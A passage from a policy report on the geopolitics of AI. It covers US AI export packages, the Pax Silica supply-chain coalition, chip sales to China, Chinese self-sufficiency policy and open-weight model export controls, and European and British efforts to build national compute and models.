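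*Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes one consortium's package, in which the business-software company Salesforce offers its cloud platform, running on American infrastructure, with a subsidiary's data-management tools. Customers use AI agents built on Salesforce's models or other companies' models. The package looks much like a cloud subscription, although the term "full-stack export" may suggest a new data centre in the buyer's country. Such a service can spread faster than a construction project, and the supplier keeps more control over it.

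On-demand applications opened on 30 November. By early December, less than three weeks after the government chose the 33 packages, no buyer had publicly signed up for any of them. On 23 November the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar, but the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) presents this as an agreement between governments and does not attribute it to the exports programme.

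### Pax Silica

Exporters can sell only what their suppliers can make, and those suppliers depend on minerals, machines and factories in many countries. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate these supply chains. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India were among those that joined in early 2026. The Netherlands, which supplies the most advanced lithography machines, attended the founding summit without signing, and Taiwan, which supplies most leading AI chips, took part as a guest.

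The declaration's signatories promise to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, look for joint investments and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. They want to work on areas ranging from mineral refining and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. The declaration is not binding, so a member can keep buying Chinese minerals without breaking a treaty. It is most useful for helping governments find projects they want to fund.

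PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Department offered up to $50 million for a system that records the origin of chips, minerals and other AI goods and verifies their suppliers. Customs officers could then clear trusted shipments faster. The department will try the system first with Panama's ports and customs agencies, then extend it to other countries if it works. The sum is far too small to pay for mines or chip factories, but border delays cost less to fix. Reliable records could also help officials notice when a shipment of chips takes an unexpected route.

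Member countries can still face new US export controls. Singapore signed the founding declaration, but in November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a new chip licence requirement for it and four other countries, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Singaporean companies might reasonably question why a partner of their government is imposing this requirement. Faster licence reviews are also worth more to exporters now that they need licences for more countries.

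### What companies offer governments

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, two months before the AI Action Plan. It offers to help governments build data centres on their territory, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and start funds for local AI companies. In return, it wants partner countries to invest in Stargate, its network of data-centre projects, including those in the United States. The company said it would coordinate with the US government and that other countries faced a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI.

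OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects, and by early 2026 it counted eleven participating countries. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the programme. Its agreements range from large data centres to ChatGPT access for schools, so the number of countries is a poor measure of how dependent any of them has become. A government that has helped pay for a data centre has much more to lose if the partnership fails than a school system that can cancel its subscriptions at the end of a contract.

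Other companies are expanding abroad without a named diplomatic programme. Microsoft said in February 2026 that it was on course to invest $50 billion in AI for poorer countries by the end of the decade. This spending serves the government's aim, but it also makes it less clear how much an official export programme can add.

### Deals that might happen anyway

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (June 2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil, who also worked on *The Compute Coalition*, object that the exports programme risks approving "deals industry would pursue anyway". If Microsoft was already going to sell cloud services to a rich country, official promotion might help Microsoft without changing which technology the country uses.

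Consensus Drift points out that the April call for proposals names no priority markets and gives officials no usable criteria for choosing them. It also sees pressure towards deals that would add little, because companies prefer easy markets and officials may favour deals that are politically useful or that well-connected businesses want. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, had recommended concentrating scarce resources on "swing markets", where companies invest less than America's strategic interest would justify. A loan guarantee for a data centre in such a country could change the outcome, whereas another introduction in London or Tokyo would not.

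The same call for proposals partly addresses this. The government considers the case for a package stronger if local buyers want AI and American help could affect whether they choose American technology or that of a country of concern, which is close to the swing-market test. But officials can designate a package for any country, and they do not have to rank proposals by how much difference public support would make. They can judge that difference better in the on-demand phase, when they can look at a particular buyer, the competing offer and the missing finance.

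The first group of packages gives the critics some support. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, and most of the other lead companies named in press reports are established exporters. Even so, a quicker licence or a federal loan could win an established exporter a contract it would otherwise lose. A buyer that was considering a Chinese system but chose an American one because of the government's help would show that the programme made a difference.

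The risk of losing customers to China also depends on the layer. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for Chinese customers. Huawei's output has since grown, but a country that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips may still struggle to get many Chinese ones, whereas it can download a Chinese open-weight model immediately. The "unforced error" that the AI Action Plan warns of is therefore a more serious danger for models than for chips, at least while Huawei has trouble supplying its home market.

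Foreign governments also have to want American AI systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, promised "a trusted, sovereign AI stack" in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). A buyer could own the data centre and keep its data there, but it would still rely on American companies for new chips and closed models. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) raises this objection in its title. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes an emerging licensing system under which other countries may need Washington's approval to build important digital infrastructure. Buyers have good reason to hesitate because switching to another supplier would be difficult, and that same difficulty makes exports attractive to the seller.

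### Selling chips to China

Nvidia extends the argument for exports to China. Its chips come with CUDA, software that programmers use to make code run efficiently on them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He argues that if they cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will write code for Huawei's, improve Huawei's software and eventually help the company win customers outside China. In May 2025 he called the chip controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years.

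Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made a similar case that July, when the government was preparing to allow H20 sales again. He wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology without getting the best chips. The later decision to allow the more powerful H200 fits that reasoning less well, because a stronger chip immediately helps Chinese developers more.

Some evidence suggests that switching is difficult. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. But advocates of withholding American chips can cite the same episode, because those chips would most help developers that struggle with Huawei's.

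Their main reply is that selling chips gives the rival more compute. Suppose Chinese developers want 300 units of compute and Huawei can make only 100. If American companies sell them another 100, Huawei still sells everything it makes and Chinese developers have twice as much compute. American chips take customers from Huawei only when the combined supply exceeds demand, and by then China no longer has a shortage. Nvidia can answer that Huawei's production will not always be so limited, and that the software that Chinese developers learn now will affect which chips they buy later.

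That answer depends on developers being free to choose. Chinese officials have already discouraged companies from buying the H20, and a government determined to build its own chip industry can require state-funded data centres to use domestic hardware even if their engineers prefer CUDA. In that case, American sales would give China extra compute during the years of shortage without securing the market afterwards.

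The AI Action Plan's position differs from Nvidia's. It recommends exports to allies and partners, and treats denying advanced compute to adversaries as a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". Someone can therefore support selling American systems to India or Japan and still oppose selling the H200 to China. The two policies conflict when a data centre in a friendly country rents its American chips to Chinese developers, which is why the Qatar agreement includes rules on remote access and checks on customers.

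## The Chinese case for self-sufficiency and open models

Chinese leaders worried about relying on foreign technology well before the United States restricted AI chips. In an April 2016 speech on internet policy, Xi Jinping said that other countries' control of China's core technology was its greatest hidden danger. He compared a company that relies on foreign components to a house built on someone else's foundations. Officials, executives and scholars now argue similarly that a foreign government can stop the supply of chips, software or models at any time, so China needs a domestic source for every layer of the AI stack. Until China has enough chips of its own, its companies can release open models to win users they lack the hardware to serve.

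### A supply that others can cut off

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. The ban ended in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its board. Huawei received no similar relief after the United States used the foreign direct product rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for it, and the company lost most of its smartphone business outside China.

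The American reversals of 2025 strengthened the case for self-sufficiency. A data centre needs replacement parts and new chips for years, so relying on Nvidia is risky even while sales are legal.

Access to foreign models can also be cut off. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) describes a June 2026 US order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Chinese officials also fear that the United States could use Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, says China needs to develop its own Mythos.

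China's pursuit of self-sufficiency is only partly a response to American controls. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' views from Stanford University, notes that official Chinese ambitions in high technology go back decades. But Chinese internet companies used to buy Nvidia's chips because they were better, and planners had little to offer them instead. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to want self-sufficiency too.

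### Plans, money and purchasing orders

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), launched the AI Plus initiative in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The State Council wants AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, but it does not define the rate. Goujon and colleagues call the targets vague and hard to quantify. The State Council also promises support for AI chips and their software, a national network of computing centres, long-term state investment and government procurement. It encourages universities to give course credit for open-source work.

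China's emphasis on using AI suits a country that is short of chips. A factory may gain as much from a cheap model that inspects parts reliably as from the world's best model. If the factory runs that model on Chinese hardware, it also adds to demand for Chinese chips.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress adopted on 12 March 2026, extends this policy to 2030. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the draft set an agenda of technological self-reliance and made AI central to industrial modernisation. In its recommendations for the plan, published in October 2025, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. Provinces, state banks and companies can tell from a five-year plan which projects are likely to get loans and permits, although the plan is not a budget.

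Much of the money for chips comes from the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". The government and state-owned investors put about 139 billion yuan into its first phase in 2014, 204 billion into a second in 2019 and 344 billion, or about $48 billion, into a third in 2024. The fund mostly buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers rather than giving grants, so it can profit if they succeed. The third phase equals about 7 percent of what America's biggest technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year, though the comparison is loose because the fund pays for factories and tools that should produce chips for many years.

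Officials have also pushed companies to buy Chinese chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied its chips had back doors. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, Chinese officials will have a better argument for distrusting American hardware. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia designed for China.

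Reuters reported a stricter order that November. New data centres with state funding could use only domestic AI chips, and projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The finance ministry went beyond chips in June 2026, barring government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government. These orders leave private data centres more freedom than public ones, although a large company that ignores informal guidance risks damaging its relations with regulators.

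Subsidies make the domestic chips easier to accept. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used these chips. Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work, so even with half-price electricity it would cost 1.25 times as much to power as Nvidia's at full price. Some cities also give AI companies vouchers for computing time. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these in July 2025. The government is also building data centres in western China, where land and power are cheaper, to serve the crowded east coast under an older programme called "East-West Compute Transfer".

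### Waste and weaker chips

Earlier spending on the same goals produced some expensive failures. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip company with plans to invest 128 billion yuan, ran out of money in 2020 before it had made chips commercially. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several managers of the Big Fund, including its head. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle. Many local governments had built data centres to attract investment, without the right chips or enough customers nearby.

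Xi has accepted part of this criticism. In July 2025 he asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The AI Plus initiative proposes to connect scattered data centres and match them with users. This could bring some idle chips into use, but it would not make old chips suitable for training.

Supporters can point to solar panels and electric cars, where China also subsidised too many companies and still came to lead the world. Chips are harder because Chinese chipmakers cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, whereas Chinese solar companies could buy the foreign machines they needed while they learned to make their own. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the Berlin think tank MERICS, Arcesati warns that betting so heavily on AI does not guarantee success.

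Orders to buy domestic chips may also slow the Chinese laboratories they are meant to protect. Goujon and colleagues report that Chinese developers have repeatedly named the shortage of compute as a core limit on competing at the frontier. Orders not to buy Nvidia's chips worsen that shortage without helping Huawei, which can already sell every chip it makes.

Defenders of the orders reply that they are meant to secure demand for Chinese chips in later years. Foundries have less reason to expand, and engineers have less reason to learn Huawei's software, if they expect buyers to return to Nvidia as soon as the United States relents. In August 2025 Huawei said it would make that software, called CANN, open source so that outsiders could improve it. The same month DeepSeek said it had chosen the number format in one of its models to suit the next generation of Chinese chips. When Jensen Huang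 argues against American controls, he warns of the same developments that Chinese planners are trying to bring about.

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that his company's best chips were a generation behind American ones but that better mathematics and large clusters could make up for the gap. But larger clusters need more chips, which China lacks, so under this strategy Chinese laboratories must accept slower progress now for a more secure supply later. That trade-off makes more sense if AI takes decades to transform the economy than if the decisive advances come in the next few years. Goujon and colleagues think China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the full stack on its own.

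### Why companies release their models

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have released many of their best models as open weights for business reasons, including a shortage of chips. If a bank in Jakarta runs a Moonshot model on its own servers, Moonshot may earn nothing, but it doesn't need compute to serve the bank's requests and can use its chips to train the next model. The bank also does not have to send confidential documents to a Chinese company.

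DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, so it has had less need than most startups to please investors or earn money quickly. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when technology is changing fast. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that keeps learning, and that publishing the team's work helped attract talented people.

Alibaba's free models can bring customers to its paid cloud service. Its Qwen models run on anyone's hardware, but a company that builds a product on Qwen may well rent the computing power from Alibaba.

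When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, its licence let almost anyone use the model freely, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the Kimi K2 name prominently. Moonshot sells access to its own models, and other hosts can offer the same weights for less, so the company was giving up some revenue for publicity.

The state has different reasons to like these releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests that people who build on Chinese technology may think better of China and buy more from its cloud companies. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies to lower their prices, which Chinese officials may welcome as an answer to the chip controls. Within China, open models let a hospital or factory adopt AI without waiting for a foreign supplier's permission.

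The order of events suggests that companies led and the state followed. Alibaba released its first Qwen weights in August 2023, two years before the government called for a thriving open-source ecosystem in its AI Plus initiative. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models were better, but the company released open models in June 2025, after DeepSeek had shown how much attention they could win. Competition explains that change at least as well as an official instruction would. Still, the government had promoted "open source and openness" since its 2017 AI plan, and it chose not to stop companies from releasing weights, though Webster has no doubt that it could.

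Chinese AI companies keep much of their work closed. Those that publish weights usually keep their training data private, so outsiders can run and modify a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only through its own services. ByteDance has released some smaller models but keeps the main versions of Doubao, one of China's most widely used AI products, closed.

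Openness also becomes less useful to individuals as models grow. Webster notes that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. The largest Chinese open models are therefore most useful to cloud companies, governments and big firms, while a small business will probably use one through another company's service. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reports that Chinese developers still compete aggressively on price even as their models get larger.

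### What may leave the country

Chinese officials have begun to treat AI companies, researchers and models as assets to protect. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. American newspapers reported in early 2025 that officials were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States. The Straits Times has since reported that China expanded its travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms. The travel curbs may protect secrets, but they make it harder for Chinese researchers to learn from foreign colleagues.

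The commerce ministry then discussed restrictions on the models themselves with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters in July 2026. The restrictions could have covered open and closed models, including some not yet released. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a three-tier system. Basic open-source tools would need only registration, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China.

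On 16 October 2026 the government published a milder draft, in which the Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) counts 14 that companies could not export and 26 that would need a licence. The proposed bans include AI that writes and mutates malicious code. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

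The draft also covers the weights and source code of large models above a performance threshold, to be set in the final version. *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of a threshold of 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten models. Under a ranking test, a Chinese model could escape control simply because newer models had pushed it out of the top ten.

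A commerce ministry spokesperson explained how the rules would apply to the various ways a model can reach foreign users:

| How a controlled model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
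| As newly released open weights | Automatic licence |
| On a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Licence |

Public comments closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. They must register licensing deals, transfers of ownership and cases where a foreigner gains control of the technology's owner, which would include a purchase like Meta's acquisition of Manus. An account linked to Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The same week, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that anyone could download the weights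 of Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

The main doubt about the Chinese position is whether open releases will continue. In a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that countries should encourage open source and that AI must remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. He does not expect fear of dissidents to end open releases, because the state already monitors Chinese platforms closely. He thinks the government is more likely to end them if a model lets outsiders attack Chinese computer systems. American and British government testers rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind the frontier, which may be one reason Chinese officials have tolerated their release.

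The ministry responds that automatic licences will let companies release models almost as soon as they apply. This is a real concession, and the exemption for published weights lets foreign users keep the models they have. But the ministry would know about important releases in advance, and it could make the licences discretionary without creating a new system. Foreign companies that build on Chinese models are therefore much less certain of getting the next version than of keeping the current one.

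The draft treats online services more leniently than weights, presumably because a company can monitor or end access to a service. But online services require compute, and the American remote-access rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent compute abroad. If Beijing restricted weights, its companies would have to serve their foreign users on the chips they have. The chip shortage therefore gives officials a reason to keep allowing open releases.

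### Public goods and exports

In the AI Plus initiative, China describes AI as an "international public good" and promises to help poorer countries build their own capacity. A month earlier, in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang had presented a similar programme, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, to foreign governments in Shanghai. The plan supports international open-source communities, shared technical standards, digital infrastructure in poorer countries and a central role for the United Nations. It came out three days after the American AI Action Plan, in which the United States asked other countries to join an alliance.

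Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, including Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Its stated aims, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, commit members to little. But the Chinese commerce ministry has promised easier technology exports among members for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making, so membership could bring practical benefits once the export controls take effect. Indonesia is also one of the five countries for which the United States introduced chip licences in November 2026.

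Chinese companies find it harder to sell hardware abroad than to give away models. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered small numbers of chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand without completing a deal. The US Commerce Department had also warned in May that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology.

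Cloud services are easier to export because foreign customers can rent them without building anything. Alibaba said in September 2025 that it would open its first data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands and add more in countries including Mexico, Japan and Malaysia. A government that dislikes depending on Amazon or Microsoft might also hesitate to depend on Alibaba, which can close an account and which Chinese law requires to assist the state's intelligence work. The argument that open models free their users from foreign control does not apply to the cloud services that run them or to Huawei's chips.

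China also needs foreign customers more than its emphasis on self-sufficiency suggests. Goujon and colleagues expect China to profit from AI mainly by selling connected devices, robots and networks. They think common security standards in the United States and allied countries could leave Chinese factories with capacity they cannot use.

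## The case for national capacity outside the two leading countries

American allies worry about depending on the United States for much the same reason Chinese planners do, and many other governments worry about depending on either country. They argue that a state that only rents AI cannot guarantee its public services, languages, industry or defence, so it needs some models and compute of its own. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in a September 2025 speech, "A European AI is essential for our future independence," as quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Two months later, French President Emmanuel Macron told a summit in Berlin that Europe should refuse to be a "vassal" in technology. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)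 that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

Governments have acted on this argument in different ways. The EU and Britain pay for public compute and support home developers, several Asian countries and Switzerland have focused on national models, and the Gulf states host American data centres.

### What a country cannot guarantee by renting

A tax office that builds its work around a foreign model needs that model to stay available for years at a price it can afford. A contract gives little protection if the supplier's government steps in, as the United States did with Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Renting AI from abroad means that "someone else holds the off switch", as the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* puts it. The university hosts Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer, so it has an interest in more public spending on compute.

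The argument about languages is partly about cost. Models process text in short pieces called tokens. A system designed mainly for English splits Hindi or Tamil words into many more tokens, so the same sentence takes more compute and costs more. Sarvam, an Indian startup, reported in 2024 that its model needed 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word in Indian languages, compared with four to eight for other multilingual models. Foreign developers could fix this too, but they have little reason to hurry for a language whose speakers bring in little revenue.

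Advocates' industrial argument is that buying from foreign companies sends money out of the country and keeps local suppliers from growing. European companies' share of their own cloud market fell from about 29 percent in 2017 to around 15 percent in 2022, according to European Commission figures in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026). The Commission also estimates that the EU spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT products and services. If public bodies bought more from local companies, those companies could spread their costs over more customers, as American exporters already do.

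Armed forces have a simpler reason to want their own systems, since they cannot send secret documents to a foreign company's servers. Cyber defence is another reason, because a country that lost access to the best models might have to defend itself against attackers who still had it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British government tests in which the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it within eighteen months. A full attempt cost about £65. They think the danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

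These needs don't all call for the same investment. A ministry that wants to keep documents secret can run an open-weight model on its own servers, while a cyber agency may want a model as good as the attackers'. National strategies are often vague about such differences. Liu and Turobov found that four of their 137 supply-chain elements account for about a third of all references in the policies they reviewed. The four are public subsidy, standards bodies, data-hosting rules, and national datasets, and none is a chip or chipmaking equipment.

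### Europe's gigafactories

The EU already has a network of public supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries. EuroHPC also oversees 19 "AI factories", which offer startups and small companies free support. Its JUPITER machine in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and is among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of that class, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027.

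On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited companies to build up to seven much larger sites called AI gigafactories. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called access to computing power on that scale "a strategic necessity" in EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Four sites must have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 in total, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100, 600,000 would equal 1.5 million H100s, less than a tenth of the world total that Stanford HAI reported this year. The sites would still more than double the EU's AI compute, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026).

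The advertised budget is €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and the rest from private investors. The public money is a promise to buy computing time once a site is running, so private backers must raise the construction money themselves. A guaranteed customer should make it easier for them to borrow. The EU can promise to buy time worth up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match it. For a site with €4 billion of equipment, the EU could promise up to €680 million.

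Most of the EU's own share is still uncertain. Open Future reports that the EU has committed €1 billion and that another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which member states have not yet agreed. National money is also arriving slowly. Bids were due on 12 November, but a week earlier EuroHPC extended the deadline for one of the two lots to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the other lot stayed at 3 December. Winners must start operating within 18 months of signing a contract, so Europe may not have a working gigafactory until the second half of 2028.

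Companies want to build AI gigafactories. Nokia, the telecom operator Telia and three smaller firms have formed a group to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Finding enough European customers may be harder. The tender lets American hyperscalers act as anchor customers, and the services they run on their part of a site may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Advocates could reply that rent from Amazon or Microsoft would pay for a European-run site whose capacity local companies could take over later. EuroHPC requires bidders that rely on a few big customers to explain how and when they will find others.

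The chips will come from American companies too. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to european.cloud (2026). The gigafactories would give Europe control of buildings and computing time but leave it dependent on the United States for hardware.

### A law on who may host public data

The Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It would sort cloud services for the public sector into four "assurance levels", each stricter about foreign control than the one before.

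| Level | Main requirements for the cloud provider |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep infrastructure and customer data in the EU; if foreign-controlled, guarantee that it need not report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government |
| 2 | Also keep all operating staff in the EU; if foreign-controlled, prevent foreign access to data and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and export controls |
| 3 | Have EU owners, or owners from a country that the Commission has approved |
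| 4 | Have no foreign control at all, including over the design and maintenance of the software |

Nearly all providers to public bodies would have to meet level 1. National governments would assess the risks in sectors such as energy, health and defence and decide which services need more protection. Level 2 is hard for American companies because they cannot promise to ignore American law. A company might have to set up a separate European operation that could keep running if the American government ordered its parent to stop.

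The Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) estimates that the strictest level would apply to only 1 percent of public-sector data, mainly in defence, national security and critical infrastructure. The Act would also make public buyers consider how much a cloud or AI supplier contributes to Europe's technology industry, but the suggested maximum for this criterion is 15 points out of 120. An American company with a better or cheaper service could easily make up those points.

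*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), written with Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, concludes that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European alternative grow. The Act treats dependence mainly as a problem of information security, so a foreign provider that manages the security risks can stay. By contrast, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that critics, most of them from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. The text was still going through the legislative process in mid-November.

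The construction provisions would require each member state to designate at least one zone where data centres get permits within 12 months. Since waiting for power costs a data centre so much, faster permits could do more for European compute than a preference worth a few points in a tender, provided the grid connection arrives as quickly as the permit.

### Mistral and the French state

Europe's case for having its own models depends heavily on one company, Mistral. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023, and it has become the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, invested €1.3 billion in a funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. ASML became the largest shareholder, but Mistral's investors also include Nvidia and several American venture capital firms.

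In late October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model (The Next Web, October 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about a terabyte of memory, more than a standard server with eight H100s has. A ministry or bank could still run the model on a few such servers or one newer machine, and would keep it if Mistral failed or a foreign buyer took over the company. Large 4 gives European governments an alternative to Chinese open-weight models of similar size, which some hesitate to use because of security concerns.

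The French state is an important customer of Mistral. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the military and related agencies use the company's models on French-controlled infrastructure. Public contracts help Mistral because it cannot match American developers' spending, and governments will pay extra for control over where a model runs.

Mistral is also acquiring compute. It announced a cloud service with 18,000 Nvidia chips in June 2025, and in March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre south of Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. That data centre is large by European standards, but a gigafactory would be at least five times as large. Much of the other money for French data centres comes from abroad. When Macron announced €109 billion of private AI investment in February 2025, the largest pledge was €30 billion to €50 billion from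 the United Arab Emirates.

### Britain as an investor and early customer

Britain has no domestic rival to Mistral in general-purpose models, although Google DeepMind does much of its work in London. The government has looked for parts of the AI industry where British companies might still compete. In April 2026 it set up the Sovereign AI Fund with £500 million to buy shares in British AI companies. The fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million and can also provide up to a million hours of chip time on public supercomputers. That equals about 1,000 chips running for six weeks, which is enough to test an idea or train a specialised model but far too little to train a frontier one.

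Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a strategy for sovereign compute, meaning domestic chips and supercomputers, on 8 June. He said in the *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* that "making sure we are sovereign" was one of the government's tasks. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* describes the same day's £1.1 billion hardware plan. The plan includes £750 million for a national AI supercomputer due in 2030, of which £400 million will pay for new kinds of chips.

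The government promised to spend £150 million of the chip money on inference chips that meet a specification agreed in advance, even though they are not yet on the market. A startup with such a promise can show investors a customer before it has finished the chip. Unlike with a subsidy, the government keeps its money if no company meets the specification. This approach suits chip design because Britain already has Arm, whose designs are in most of the world's smartphones. Catching up in fabrication would take many years and cost far more.

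Starmer left office later in the year, but the new government kept the policy. According to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), the October budget contained more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies. HM Treasury lists £415 million for biosecurity, cyber defence and AI model testing, and £60 million more for the fund's investments in companies. The new biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so one of the package's main national institutions will rely on American AI from the start.

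In November the fund joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a chip designer in London and Bristol, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The round was larger than the fund's original budget, and the other investors included CapitalG, owned by Google's parent company. The government gets a stake in a promising company and a better chance of keeping its jobs in Britain, but it doesn't get control. Fractile will still need a foreign foundry to make its most advanced chips.

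### National models in Asia and Switzerland

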